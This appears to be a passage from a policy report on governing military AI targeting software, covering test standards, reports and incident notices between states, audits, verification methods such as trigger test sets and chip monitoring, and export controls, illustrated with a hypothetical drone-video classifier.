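A protocol could standardise how states measure performance but leave most pass marks to each state. A navy and an army would both report their test conditions, number of trials and errors, but could set different pass marks. However, a state could test only in very easy conditions, such as an empty desert, and advertise the result. This would be less attractive if certificates were valid only in the tested conditions. States could also agree a minimum pass mark for the most dangerous uses, such as attacks in towns.

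Commanders may also object that there is no time for 3,000 trials during a war. Article 36 makes no exception for urgency, but technical rules without one would probably fail in the first emergency. A protocol could let a senior official waive some tests for a limited time, such as 60 days, and require a record of the skipped tests. When the waiver expired, B would have to complete the tests or return to the last approved version.

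## Reporting and transparency between states

If a faulty update led B's forces to hit an ambulance, a neighbouring state would judge whether the strike was a mistake partly by what B had told it beforehand and what B told it in the next hour. Confidence-building measures exist for situations like this. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, proposed basing such measures for military AI on all countries' shared interest in avoiding unintended war.

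### What states could report, and when

States could publish their doctrine and policy before they acquire a system. B might announce, for example, that an officer must approve every strike its software recommends. Such statements reveal almost nothing an enemy could use, so states will agree to publish them most easily. But they are weak evidence of what B's forces do. The United States has published its directive on autonomous weapons, yet outsiders can't tell whether any weapon has gone through the senior review it requires.

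At deployment, states could declare the systems or functions they have in service. For example, a state could declare that its forces use a program to rank targets and that the program can't fire a weapon. If the state then struck an unexpected target, a neighbour that knew this would at least consider a software fault as the cause. The declaration would also reveal to rivals a capability that the state may prefer to hide.

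States give notice of tests and deployments before they happen. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of every strategic ballistic missile launch. Without notice, the other side would detect the launch and might take it for the start of a nuclear war. The same reasoning applies to a trial of fifty autonomous drones near a border, but not to a laboratory test, which no outsider can see or misread. Notices of the example system's monthly updates would also achieve little, and they would tell an enemy exactly when B's officers were working with an unfamiliar version.

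Incident reports come after something has gone wrong in use. They are the most urgent kind of report and the hardest to design.

### What to reveal about data, classifiers and use

As well as naming a function, a declaration could describe the training data, the categories into which the classifier sorts objects, and how forces use the results. In each area, some facts would reassure a neighbour with little risk to the declaring state, while others would help the neighbour defeat the system.

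B could report what kinds of sources its training images came from, how old the images are and whether anyone checked the labels. Age matters because outdated data reportedly led to the American strike on a girls' school in Iran. B would almost certainly refuse to hand over the images or say where they came from. A training set full of one neighbour's roads would reveal that B was preparing to fight that neighbour, and a set without snow would suggest to an adversary that it should attack in winter.

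B could list the broad types of vehicle its classifier is designed to detect and the types it marks as protected, such as ambulances. An enemy might then hide soldiers in ambulances, but it already knows that B may not normally attack ambulances. B would want to keep secret which vehicles the classifier confuses and the confidence level at which it flags one.

On use, B could report who approves a strike, what kinds of target the software may propose and whether the software is connected to a weapon. The number of targets per officer per hour would be better evidence of human control, but it would also reveal how fast B can fight. B might agree to publish a minimum time for each decision instead. Some armies would refuse even that, because an enemy could work out from the minimum how quickly it has to move.

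War on the Rocks describes how each additional assurance may expose strategically valuable information, while efforts to limit the exposure leave doubts that domestic opponents of an agreement can use to demand more assurance. The article's test case is an agreement to declare large AI training runs in advance, but reporting the example system's error rates would create the same problem. A neighbour would learn more from B's error rate at dusk than from any policy statement, and so would an enemy planning to move its tanks at dusk. States will therefore probably agree to report their procedures long before they report performance.

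### The record of existing reports

Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have exchanged annual returns since 1987. A record 113 states filed one in 2024, about 60% of the 189 parties counted by CBW Events, a service that follows the talks, in *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025). The convention's support unit had received 102 returns by mid-August 2025, 14 more than at the same point a year earlier, according to a briefing transcribed in the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025). The number of parties that had never filed fell from 62 in 2020 to 35. Much of this progress probably comes from training, as the unit and its partners have run 55 courses since 2022.

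Far fewer people read the returns. The support unit polled about 60 of the national officials who handle them, and only 7% said they regularly looked at other states' returns, while 59% rarely or never did. About 65% of the returns filed in 2025 were open only to other parties, so outside researchers couldn't read those instead. Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC confidence building measures*, also point to doubts about whether the returns are complete and accurate. In the support unit's poll, 77% of those who answered saw value in discussing the returns together. A scheme for military AI should therefore include a meeting at which states question each other about their reports.

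States have made only minor changes to the forms since 1991. In August 2026 they were still arguing over how to handle proposals for new ones, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Forms for military AI would go out of date much sooner, so a technical body would need the power to revise them without renegotiating the whole agreement.

The UN Register of Conventional Arms has a lower response rate. Since the Register was created in 1991, the UN has asked all members to report their imports and exports of seven categories of major weapons each year, and it now also asks about small arms. In 2024, 65 states reported, about a third of the UN's membership and down from 74 in 2023, according to UNODA. Yet UNODA estimates that the Register captures around 90% of the volume of the global arms trade, because the largest exporters report fairly consistently.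 Because a transfer involves two states, an exporter's report can also reveal what an importer left out.

The Register covers armed drones but has no category for the software that chooses their targets. If states added one, A could report the sale of the example system even if B did not. Such a change is possible, since the General Assembly adapted the Register's scope for small arms in December 2025, according to UNODA's *Note verbale UNROCA Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026). But if B's army built the software itself, neither state would have a transfer to report.

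Making reports compulsory might not help much. The Arms Trade Treaty legally requires its parties to report their arms imports and exports every year. *Ten Years of ATT Reporting* (Stohl and Bramlett, 2025) found that 50 of the 113 states with a report due in 2025 filed it on time, and that 72 (64%) had filed by early October, hardly better than the rate for the biological returns. Of the 41 states that had not filed, 26 were least developed countries, small island states or both.

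Many governments seem to lack the staff to file reports rather than the willingness. Bhutan made this argument about the biological returns in August 2025, and other delegations agreed, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025). Delegations also warned that asking for more detail would probably reduce the number of returns. A third of the officials in the support unit's poll already spent more than two weeks on their returns. For military AI, a state with no targeting software should be able to report that in one line.

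### Reporting incidents

AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes the most dangerous kind of incident, in which an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network or launches a military cyber operation and the affected government has minutes to decide whether the other side attacked it. The experts, who take part in a US-China dialogue that helps inform official talks, urged both governments to prepare for such cases.

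Officials have to be able to recognise an incident before anyone knows its cause. If B hits an ambulance, it may take weeks to find out whether the software, the officer or the pilot made the mistake. A rule that applied only to "AI failures" would let B delay reporting until the investigation ended. States could instead require a report whenever a covered system played a part in harm its operators did not intend, or would have if someone had not stepped in. This would include near misses, such as an officer rejecting an ambulance at the top of the list, which are usually more common than accidents and less embarrassing to discuss.

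Different recipients need different information at different speeds. A possible schedule for the example system would be:

| Who needs to know | Deadline | What B tells them |
|---|---|---|
| A state that could take the incident for an attack | Minutes | B did not order this and is stopping it |
| The company in A, A's government and other armies using the same version | 72 hours | The version, what it did and whether B has withdrawn it |
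| All states in the scheme | 30 days | A preliminary account, without details that expose a weakness |
| All states in the scheme | Once a year | The number of incidents and near misses, and what B changed |

The second row is modeled on a practice in civil aviation. When an airliner crashes, the state where it crashed notifies the states responsible for its design and manufacture, among others, because other aircraft may have the same defect. Similarly, if another army runs the same version of the example system, its officers may make the same mistake within hours.

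B's notice to a rival also has to be believable, because a government could attack an ambulance convoy deliberately and blame the software. The notice would carry more weight if B also took steps that put it at a disadvantage, such as withdrawing the version from service and preserving its logs for an investigator. In the middle of a war, B might refuse to do either, and its enemy might not believe any notice. Immediate notices are therefore likely to be most useful in peacetime or early in a crisis.

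Reporting between states depends on officers disclosing the problems they notice, which they may not do if they fear punishment. American aviation addresses that fear by separating the people who collect reports from the people who punish. Pilots can report their mistakes to NASA instead of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates them. NASA removes the names before sharing what it has learned, and the FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of an unintentional violation some other way, a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days can usually still avoid a fine or suspension, provided the pilot has no other recent violations.

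B could copy most of this arrangement. An office outside the chain of command would receive reports from officers and the company's engineers, remove the names and pass on the lessons. B could promise not to discipline anyone for an honest mistake, but it couldn't extend that promise to war crimes, which states have a duty to prosecute. As in aviation, the protection would work best for near misses. B itself would have no such protection abroad, because no other state can promise that a report won't lead to condemnation or claims for compensation.

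### The US-China alert proposal

On 20 September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. The two governments agreed to keep talking about AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Experts saw room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management, despite deep mistrust and accusations of AI theft. Bessent wanted more transparency between the world's two leading AI powers (Sedensky 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*).

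Progress since then has been slow. On 3 October the United States was still only planning to propose the system, according to Brown's *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (2026). Later that month Robin Geiss, the head of UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, cited the proposal as evidence that concern about AI was prompting major powers to act, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). EconoTimes, a small news site, reported in *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) that by 12 November the two governments were developing a direct channel for serious incidents involving their "superintelligence" models and planned to exchange good practice in testing advanced models.

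A channel limited to the most advanced models would leave out the example system and most of the targeting software that armies use today. It would still set a useful precedent, because the two countries would have to agree on what counts as serious and who answers the call. Getting an answer can be difficult. In February 2023, the Pentagon said that China had declined a call between the two defence chiefs after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon. An agreement could at least require each side to acknowledge a message within a set time, even if it had no reply yet.

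### A declaration for the example system

State B could fit its annual declaration on one page:

| Item | B's entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Finds vehicles in drone video and ranks them as possible targets |
| Origin | A company in state A adapted it from a general-purpose model |
| Status | In service; the company retrains it monthly |
| Data | Military and commercial drone video; the company records the source and date of each set. Locations withheld |
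| Categories | Looks for military vehicles; marks ambulances and school buses as protected |
| Human role | An officer views the video and approves each strike |
| Connection to weapons | None |
| Limits on use | B restricts the terrain and time of day. Details withheld |
| Testing and legal review | Dates of the last full test and legal review; test method. Results withheld |
| Changes this year | Twelve updates; no new target category, underlying model or connection to a weapon |
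| Incidents this year | Two near misses, no accidents; B corrected the cause of both |
| Contact | A duty officer who answers at any hour |

The entry on connection to weapons matters most to a neighbour, because such a link could bypass the officer. B should report a change to that entry before it takes effect, instead of waiting for the next annual declaration. B withholds the limits on use because an enemy who knew that B used the software only by day would move at night.

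Nobody outside B could confirm most of this page without audits or inspections, but the page would give other governments specific statements to question. If a former officer later revealed that the software had been linked to drones all along, B couldn't claim that it hadn't been asked about such a link.

### Who reports

A common objection is that voluntary reports come mainly from the states that worry others least. The history of returns under the Biological Weapons Convention supports this objection, and also suggests that false reports can leave anyone who trusts them worse off than someone who never read them. The Soviet Union began filing returns in 1987, while Biopreparat, its secret biological weapons programme, was still making anthrax.

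The arms trade figures support the objection less clearly. China filed its 2024 report under the Arms Trade Treaty on time, while France and Austria hadn't filed theirs by October 2025. Most of the missing reports came from small or poor countries that few governments regard as a threat. However, the United States and Russia, two of the largest arms exporters, are outside the treaty, so its response rate doesn't cover them.

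The number of participants is therefore a poor measure of success. Declarations from the few states that build and export most targeting software would cover most of the problem, as the Register does for the arms trade. A hundred one-line returns from states without such software would provide no reassurance. China, Russia and Israel all sent the UN their views on military AI in 2025, though a statement of views is much easier to give than a declaration. They would be more likely to declare their systems if their rivals did so at the same time, and could start with the entries on human role and connection to weapons, which reveal the least about performance.

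## Audits and verification

State B's claim that it had two near misses this year is only as reliable as the logs its officers kept. In an audit, officials from outside the unit would check those logs. A neighbouring state can't do that, and if B sent a copy, the neighbour would want to know that nobody had rewritten the entries first. Verification between states is much harder than an audit because it has to satisfy governments that have good reason to distrust each other, though it would draw on many of the same records.

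### The records an auditor needs

An auditor can't reconstruct a decision that nobody wrote down. To follow the example system from the ministry's first request to a strike, an auditor would need five kinds of record:

| Record | Who keeps it | What it contains | How an auditor can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | B's ministry | Permitted targets and places, the officer's role | Compare it with what units use the software for |
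| Data sources | Company in A | Origin and date of each set of images, who labelled it | Pick images at random and trace each one back |
| Test results | Company and B's testers | Version, conditions, number of trials and errors | Rerun part of the test on a stored copy |
| Changes | Company and B's armed forces | What changed each month and who accepted it | Compare the software in use with the accepted version |
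| Human decisions | B's officers | The ranking, the officer's decision and the time it took | Compare entries with drone video and strike reports |

The auditor can confirm that an officer's workstation runs the accepted version, without reading any code, by comparing the digital fingerprints of the installed and accepted files. A digital fingerprint is a short string of characters that a standard program computes from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the fingerprint.

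The fingerprint should cover the settings and written instructions as well as the model. The ICRC's *Collaboration without over-reliance* (2026) points out that suppliers make choices relevant to the law of war, such as the threshold at which software classifies something as a target. If an engineer lowered that threshold from 0.9 to 0.7, the example system would flag more vehicles without retraining.

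The logs also need protection against later editing. B's software could add to each entry a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous one, and send the latest fingerprint to an office outside the unit every night. If anyone then altered an old entry, the fingerprints would no longer match. An officer could still record a false reason at the time, so auditors would have to compare the log with other evidence. Some problems appear only when entries are examined together. If a unit approved 400 rankings in a week at an average of four seconds each, every entry might look normal on its own.

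Few inspectors could see all five records. The company's quality staff can examine the training data but not B's strike logs, and they may have helped build the product. An office in B's defence ministry that is separate from the project could see both if the company gives it access. A national audit office or parliamentary committee is further from the chain of command, but it may lack engineers and security clearances. B could hire a specialist firm for the technical work and have it report to the ministry's office, with a summary for parliament. The firm should not depend on the company in A for its fee.

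### Access through procurement contracts

B has no legal authority over a company in A, so most of its access must come from the contract. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a SIPRI report (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), treats buying as the point where armies can turn general principles into duties for suppliers. It divides a typical purchase into six phases: assessing the need, specifying technical requirements, inviting offers, evaluating and negotiating, managing the contract and delivery, and reviewing the result.

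Goussac and Boulanin want the ministry to write requirements that are explicit, testable and suitable for a contract before it invites offers, because safeguards are hard to add later. In the contract, the ministry and the supplier then agree on what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who is accountable for which failures. The ministry can also require the documents its lawyers need and provide for repeated legal reviews as the software changes.

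For the example system, B could ask for:

- the data records, test results and version history with each monthly update;
- notice of any change to the threshold, the written instructions or the underlying model;
- a stored copy of every version B has accepted, so that investigators can rerun it after an incident;
- access to the company's premises and staff for an independent evaluator;
- the same rights over subcontractors, as far as the company can obtain them.

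These rights are useful only if B has someone to exercise them. Goussac and Boulanin stress that demanding assurances from a supplier is different from verifying them. They recommend that states keep their own technical experts, rely on trusted outside evaluators, or do both.

Some governments have started to lay the groundwork for auditing military AI. A 2022 Pentagon strategy called for standard contract language on independent testing, performance monitoring and what to do when forces can't use a system in line with the department's ethical principles. In November 2025 the British defence ministry launched a pilot platform, the AI Model Arena, to evaluate models against its own benchmarks. Each British command also has a senior officer for responsible AI, so an auditor at least has a named person to question.

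Ukrainian military units can choose directly from more than 1,000 products on Brave1, a state-led marketplace. The products reportedly go through a legal and ethical review first, but few details are public. A unit that buys from a catalogue is unlikely to negotiate audit rights for each purchase, so the state would have to make those rights a condition of listing.

Pressure to buy quickly makes careful auditing harder. Representatives of Palantir and Anduril, two American defence technology companies, told a British parliamentary committee that AI product timelines run to weeks or months. Goussac and Boulanin found it difficult to establish how states carry out their commitments on responsible AI within faster procedures. If an audit of the example system took three months, the company would have replaced the software three times before the audit ended, so B needs stored copies. The problem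 is worse if B rents the software as a cloud service, because the supplier can update it continuously and B may never hold a copy.

Suppliers also have trade secrets. An evaluator who signed a confidentiality agreement could read the data records of the company in A and give B only the findings. That might satisfy the company, but the developer of the general-purpose model has no contract with B and may refuse to give any evaluator access.

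### UNIDIR's guidelines for industry

B would find these clauses easier to obtain if suppliers already expected them. UNIDIR is working with the UN human rights office on voluntary guidelines for companies that develop military AI. UNIDIR (2026) launched the project in February at a summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain. According to ABC News, it was still developing the guidelines in October and planned to consult defence technology companies, software developers, subcontractors and investors.

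The planned guidelines are meant to give companies a common baseline and governments a clearer idea of responsible procurement, according to UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain*. UNIDIR focuses on decisions about design, data, testing, maintenance and support. *Industry responsibility in developing military AI* (Khotcholava, 2026) gives the main reason for starting with companies, which is that they make the choices that shape these systems long before deployment.

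Contributors include Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation. Some others chose not to be listed publicly. A company can contribute without endorsing the guidelines or accepting any binding commitment.

An auditor couldn't enforce guidelines on those terms, but B could copy them into its contract, which would make ignoring them a breach. Whether this helps depends on how specific the guidelines are. An auditor could easily check a guideline to keep every fielded version for ten years, but would find it almost impossible to check one to keep suitable records.

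SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026) examines the danger that companies will gain too much influence over the rules meant to restrain them. UNIDIR would struggle to write useful guidelines without engineers who know how suppliers work, but those engineers' employers have an interest in guidelines that require only what they already do. Publishing each contributor's comments on the drafts would make undue influence easier to spot, though some companies might then decline to take part.

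### What other states can observe

Rival states have no contract giving them access to each other's systems, so they have traditionally relied on measurement to verify compliance. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, and inspectors couldn't distinguish the two from the outside. Experts developed a detector that could do so by measuring neutrons from the warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) contrasts this case with AI. Trained experts could check the neutron readings against an objective standard, but no instrument gives a comparable reading for a neural network. Interpretability researchers try to work out how such networks produce their outputs, but their methods don't yet provide evidence that experts would generally accept.

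States could instead regulate weapons' visible features and leave their software unregulated. Lamberth and Scharre suggest limits on physical features such as size, weight, endurance and payload. If states feared swarms of small anti-personnel drones, for instance, they could ban all small armed drones, whatever their software. Inspectors could check compliance fairly easily. But the ban would also cover remotely piloted drones, which few armies are likely to give up after seeing how much Ukraine has relied on cheap drones.

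Lamberth and Scharre also suggest rules about behaviour that others can observe, such as how autonomous ships act near other vessels. Such rules might prevent some accidents at sea, but they wouldn't work for nuclear command, where a rival can't see what the AI does, or for the example system, which produces a list on a screen inside B's headquarters.

Monitoring devices on military computers could alert inspectors whenever the software changed. Lamberth and Scharre warn that a routine improvement on the eve of a conflict might then look like a violation. The example system is retrained monthly, so it would trigger an alert every month. States could avoid these alerts by storing approved code in hardware that nobody can rewrite, but B would have to give up the monthly retraining.

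### Checking the model

Thomas Reinhold, a German peace researcher, has proposed checking a model by training it again. The inspected state declares its training data, and inspectors train a clean copy on it. They give the copy and the fielded model the same inputs. If the fielded model recognises a type of vehicle that the copy doesn't, the state may have used undeclared training data.

Rerunning the training of a small image classifier might take inspectors only hours. But even if the company has reported its training accurately, the rerun will rarely produce an identical model, because training usually starts from random values and takes the images in random order. Inspectors would have to tolerate some differences, so they could miss a small breach. They could get a closer match if the company had recorded the random values and they used the same chips and software as the company.

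The data is a bigger obstacle. B would have to show inspectors the drone footage it most wants to protect, including footage from recent operations if the company retrains on it. With the example system, inspectors could also repeat only the adaptation, because the company in A doesn't have the general-purpose model's training data, and retraining a large model from the beginning could cost many millions of dollars.

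Reinhold has also proposed trigger test sets, which are collections of inputs chosen to bring out a forbidden behaviour if the model is capable of it. If states had agreed that targeting software must never recommend an ambulance as a target, inspectors could run the software on 500 clips of ambulances and check whether it listed any as targets. They would not need access to the code or the training data.

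This kind of test is better at revealing a breach than at proving compliance. If several ambulances appeared on the list, B would need to explain why. If none did, inspectors would know only that this version had passed the test on these clips. As with B's own tests, they would need new clips each time. They should also record the fingerprint of the version they tested, since B could replace it the next day.

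### Six layers for large models

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, start from the computers. They consider work that uses thousands of advanced AI chips for several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that the declared work follows the rules, and also that nobody is doing undeclared work in known data centres or hidden ones. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of evidence:

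- Chip security features. The chips keep traces of what they run, for confidential analysis. This could leave the smallest margin of error, but inspectors would have to trust the chips' suppliers, and owners might have to replace insecure chips.
- Network taps. Devices that both sides have vetted intercept data travelling between chips, and inspectors compare it with the declared work. Owners could add taps to existing chips, although the strongest versions need new hardware nearby.
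- Analog sensors. Inspectors measure physical quantities such as power use. They repeat samples of the declared work on trusted computers and check that the declared total accounts for all the computing the centre could have done.
- Whistleblower programmes. Staff get a protected way to report violations.
- Interviews. Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies.
- National intelligence. Governments collect their own evidence, which others may find hard to confirm.

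States could begin with whistleblowers and interviews fairly soon, because these need no new technology. Their value is uncertain, since it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until engineers make substantial progress on a list of unsolved problems. They also warn that verification without proper limits could expose secrets and concentrate power among those who run it.

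Most of this technology would be no help with small battlefield models. Ten thousand advanced chips can draw more than ten megawatts, enough for a small town, whereas a workstation running the example system may draw less than a kettle. The methods compare roughly as follows:

| Method | Large general-purpose model | Small battlefield model |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on visible features | Possible, because large data centres are hard to hide | Only if the owner builds it into a distinctive vehicle or weapon |
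| Retraining on declared data | Too expensive in full; inspectors could repeat samples | Practical if the owner trained it from scratch and shares the data |
| Trigger test sets | Easy to run, but the model has too many uses to cover | Best fit, because the task is narrow |
| Chip features, taps and sensors | Best fit, once the technology is ready | Poor fit, because a few ordinary computers are enough |
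| Whistleblowers and interviews | Useful, because many people work on the model | Useful, though fewer people may know |
| National intelligence | Useful, especially for finding hidden data centres | Harder without a source inside or captured equipment |

Checks on large models would still give other states some information about military AI, perhaps including whether the original developer had tested its model for dangerous abilities. But the company in A gives the model its military function later, using far less computing, and that work would fall below the scale Baker and colleagues consider.

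### Inspecting a sample

Inspectors are unlikely to have time to examine every targeting program in an army, so they would probably choose some at random. Suppose a state declares 100 systems, five of them break the rules, and inspectors examine 20. A breach goes unseen only if the system is among the 80 they leave alone. The chance that all five are in that group is:

80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96 ≈ 0.32

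If five of a state's 100 systems break the rules and inspectors examine 20 chosen at random, they have about a 68% chance of picking at least one of the five. A second round of 20, again drawn at random from all 100, would raise the total chance to about 90% if the state had corrected nothing. To reach 95% in a single round, inspectors would have to examine 45 systems. If only one of the 100 broke the rules, a round of 20 would have a 20% chance of including it.

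These figures assume that inspectors recognise every breach they encounter. Inspectors would probably miss many in software, where a clean test result proves little. If they recognised only half, the chance of catching at least one of the five in a round of 20 would fall from 68% to about 41%.

The calculation also covers only declared systems. If the state left the five offending systems off its list, inspectors could examine all 95 of the others and find nothing. Chemical weapons inspectors had the same difficulty with the bombs that Syria never declared. Inspectors would need other evidence of undeclared software, such as an engineer's report, a supplier's sales records that don't match the buyer's declaration, or national intelligence.

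Governments have to judge what chance of detection is enough, because there is no formula for it. In early 1963, during talks on banning nuclear tests, the Soviet Union offered up to three inspections a year on its territory and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but inspectors might use their visits to spy. War on the Rocks describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

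The number of inspections is only one part of a verification system's design. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish research centre on nuclear disarmament, has scored the verification systems of 31 arms control agreements on the number of mechanisms, the depth of inspectors' access, the inspectors' independence, whether inspections happen automatically or on request, the provisions for national monitoring such as satellites, and the phases covered. Random inspections of AI systems by an international team could be both independent and automatic. But if the inspectors saw only test certificates, their access would be too shallow to find much.

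### The double black box

Even with deep access, inspectors might not understand what they found. Ashley Deeks, an American law professor, uses the term "double black box" for opaque AI inside secretive national security agencies. Deeks writes mainly about whether a democracy can hold its own agencies to account, but foreign inspectors face the same two barriers. B's secrecy keeps them away from the software, and if B let them in, they might find billions of numbers and no readable rule for ranking lorries.

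Each barrier makes the other worse. Outsiders who can't understand a model can often learn a lot by studying its results over thousands of cases, but B keeps the cases secret. B's officers know the cases but may not be able to explain why the software ranked one vehicle above another. If B blamed a bad strike on an unpredictable error in the model, outsiders couldn't easily check whether that was true.

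Armies have reasons for secrecy besides avoiding blame, since openness can reveal their weaknesses to an enemy. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses this problem by allowing managed access during challenge inspections. The host may cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and restrict sample analysis, but it must make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concern in another way.

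B could similarly run the inspectors' ambulance clips on its own computer, in a closed room, and let them see only whether an ambulance appeared on the list of targets. The inspectors could also pick log entries at random and read them with the locations blacked out. Lamberth and Scharre think future methods might verify how software behaves without revealing private information about it.

Managed access would protect many of B's secrets, but inspectors could still work out what the software misses from yes-or-no answers on thousands of clips. B would therefore limit the number and type of clips, which would make a clean result weaker evidence. Managed access also wouldn't let inspectors find systems that B has hidden or understand a model that its own makers don't understand. In wartime, B would be unlikely to admit an enemy's inspectors on any terms.

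B could prepare for that in peacetime by depositing fingerprints with a neutral body, one for each software version it accepted and one for each day's decision log. The fingerprints would reveal almost nothing about the software or the targets. If B's forces later hit an ambulance, B could give the stored version and the log to an investigator, who would check that both matched the deposits. A match wouldn't prove that the officers had been running that version, or that their log entries were honest. But B could have changed the log only before that night's deposit, and it couldn't have created a less incriminating version of the software after the strike.

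## Export and transfer controls

An export control is a national law that requires a licence to send certain goods, software or information abroad. State B can keep foreign inspectors out, but it can't lawfully buy the example system if State A's government refuses the company a licence to sell it. States already apply export controls to weapons and many dual-use goods. For military AI, they would have to decide which parts of a system to control and whether officials could stop those parts from leaving the country.

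### From control list to penalty

The company in A first compares its product with a control list, which describes military and dual-use items by their technical specifications. If the product matches an entry, the company applies for a licence and tells the government who will use the software and for what. Officials then assess the end user and the end use. They might ask whether B's army is the real recipient, whether B has passed weapons on before and how its forces treat civilians. They can refuse the licence or attach conditions, such as a ban on resale.

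A company that exports without a licence risks fines and the loss of its right to export. In the United States, people who do so deliberately face up to 20 years in prison. Emailing a file abroad can count as an export. American law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign engineer in the United States as a "deemed export" to the engineer's home country.

Governments coordinate their export control lists through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that covers conventional arms and dual-use goods. The lists are not legally binding, but members write them into national law and make their own licensing decisions. The group changes its lists only by consensus, so Russia, like any other member, can block a change. China and Israel are not members.

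The Arms Trade Treaty is binding and requires its parties to assess, before approving an export, the risk that the buyer would use the arms for serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law. They must refuse the export if that risk is overriding. The treaty covers eight categories of arms, from battle tanks to rifles, along with ammunition and parts, but has no category for software. A party would have to assess an armed drone with target-ranking software built in, but the example system on its own would probably fall outside the treaty. A's government would still have a reason to make the same assessment, because the Geneva Conventions oblige all states to "ensure respect" for humanitarian law, as SIPRI points out.

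### What a list can cover

The parts of an AI system differ in how precisely a rule can define them and how easily officials can stop a transfer:

| Item | Can a rule define it? | Can officials stop a transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-making equipment | Yes, by type and precision | Usually; few companies make the best machines, which need regular servicing |
| Chips | Yes, by processing performance | Often, though smugglers can route them through other countries |
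| Remote access to chips | Fairly well, by computing power and customer | Partly, if data centres check who their customers are |
| Finished military systems | Yes, if the maker designed them for armed forces | Often for hardware, less often for software sold alone |
| Training data | Only if someone collected or labelled it for a military task | Rarely |
| Algorithms | Poorly, because most have countless uses | Hardly ever; researchers publish most of them |
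| Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | By the computing used in training, a poor guide to military use | Only while the developer keeps them secret |

A set of images labelled by type of tank has an obvious military function, which chips lack, but it fits on a memory stick.

### When data and models need a licence

In 2026 Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI examined how existing control lists apply to algorithms, training data and models. Under the Wassenaar definitions, these can count as software or technology. Software needs a licence if a list names it, or if someone "specially designed or modified" it for developing, producing or using a listed item. Technology means information such as blueprints or models, and could include training data. Technology needs a licence only if it is "required" for a listed item to reach the performance or functions that the list controls. Information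 in the public domain is generally exempt from both rules.

States interpret these tests differently, and exporters struggle to apply them. Brockmann suggests looking for evidence at each stage of development. A basic learning algorithm has so many uses that it would rarely be "required", even if the finished model needs a licence. Raw data is not special either, but how people select and label it increasingly reveals what they want the model to do. The choice of classifiers can provide more evidence.

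In the example system, the general-purpose model would probably meet neither test. Unlabelled drone video of open country might not meet them either, but clips labelled by type of tank would come much closer. The method works best when arms producers build their own datasets, as many do. It works less well for off-the-shelf data and models, which armies can use even though their makers intended them for many purposes. Brockmann warns that controlling all of these would seriously disrupt trade and AI development.

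Enforcement is difficult because nearly all these transfers are electronic and customs officers never see them. Authorities have to rely on specialised audits and digital forensics to prove violations. Some companies and researchers may not realise they are exporters.

There is also a gap in the norms behind the lists. Treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons give licensing officials clear guidance on when to refuse an export. No comparable agreement identifies the military uses of AI that need strict control, even though states have discussed autonomy and target selection for years. SIPRI recommends that states:

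- set out which end uses of AI should trigger controls and which need the strictest, such as integration into fully autonomous weapons;
- explain when they consider data or models "required" or "specially designed";
- add entries to the Wassenaar or European Union lists for specific sensitive technologies, such as facial recognition, with technical parameters;
- extend controls on military end use to more high-risk destinations and users.

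States should name the end uses first, because an official can't decide whether data is required for a dangerous function until states have said which functions are dangerous. New Wassenaar entries would probably take longest. Members have agreed only narrow entries for some other new technologies, such as one for 3D-printing equipment that makes parts for gas turbine engines (Jones 2021, *Trading Emerging Technologies*). Attempts to control 3D printers through the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2014 and the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016 failed.

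A precise entry can also go out of date. In January 2020 the United States temporarily required licences for software much like the example system. The rule covered programs that let a user mark objects such as vehicles in geospatial images, then train a deep convolutional neural network to find more of them. Most vision models used that design at the time, but many newer ones use designs that the wording would miss. An entry describing only the task would have lasted longer, though it would also have covered more civilian mapping software.

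### The intrusion-software listing

The Wassenaar members had already tried to list software by its function. In 2013 Britain and France persuaded them to add controls on tools for "intrusion software", after reports that European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents. The definition covered software that evades a computer's monitoring tools or defeats its protections, and then extracts data or changes how programs run. The members controlled the tools for generating, operating and delivering intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

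Security researchers do many of the same things for good reasons. A researcher who found a flaw in a foreign company's product and wrote an attack to prove it might have needed a licence to send the company the details. Firms that test their clients' defences also use tools that deliver intrusion software. When the United States proposed a rule to implement the listing in 2015, the industry objected so strongly that the government withdrew it. The same year, HP dropped its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal complications.

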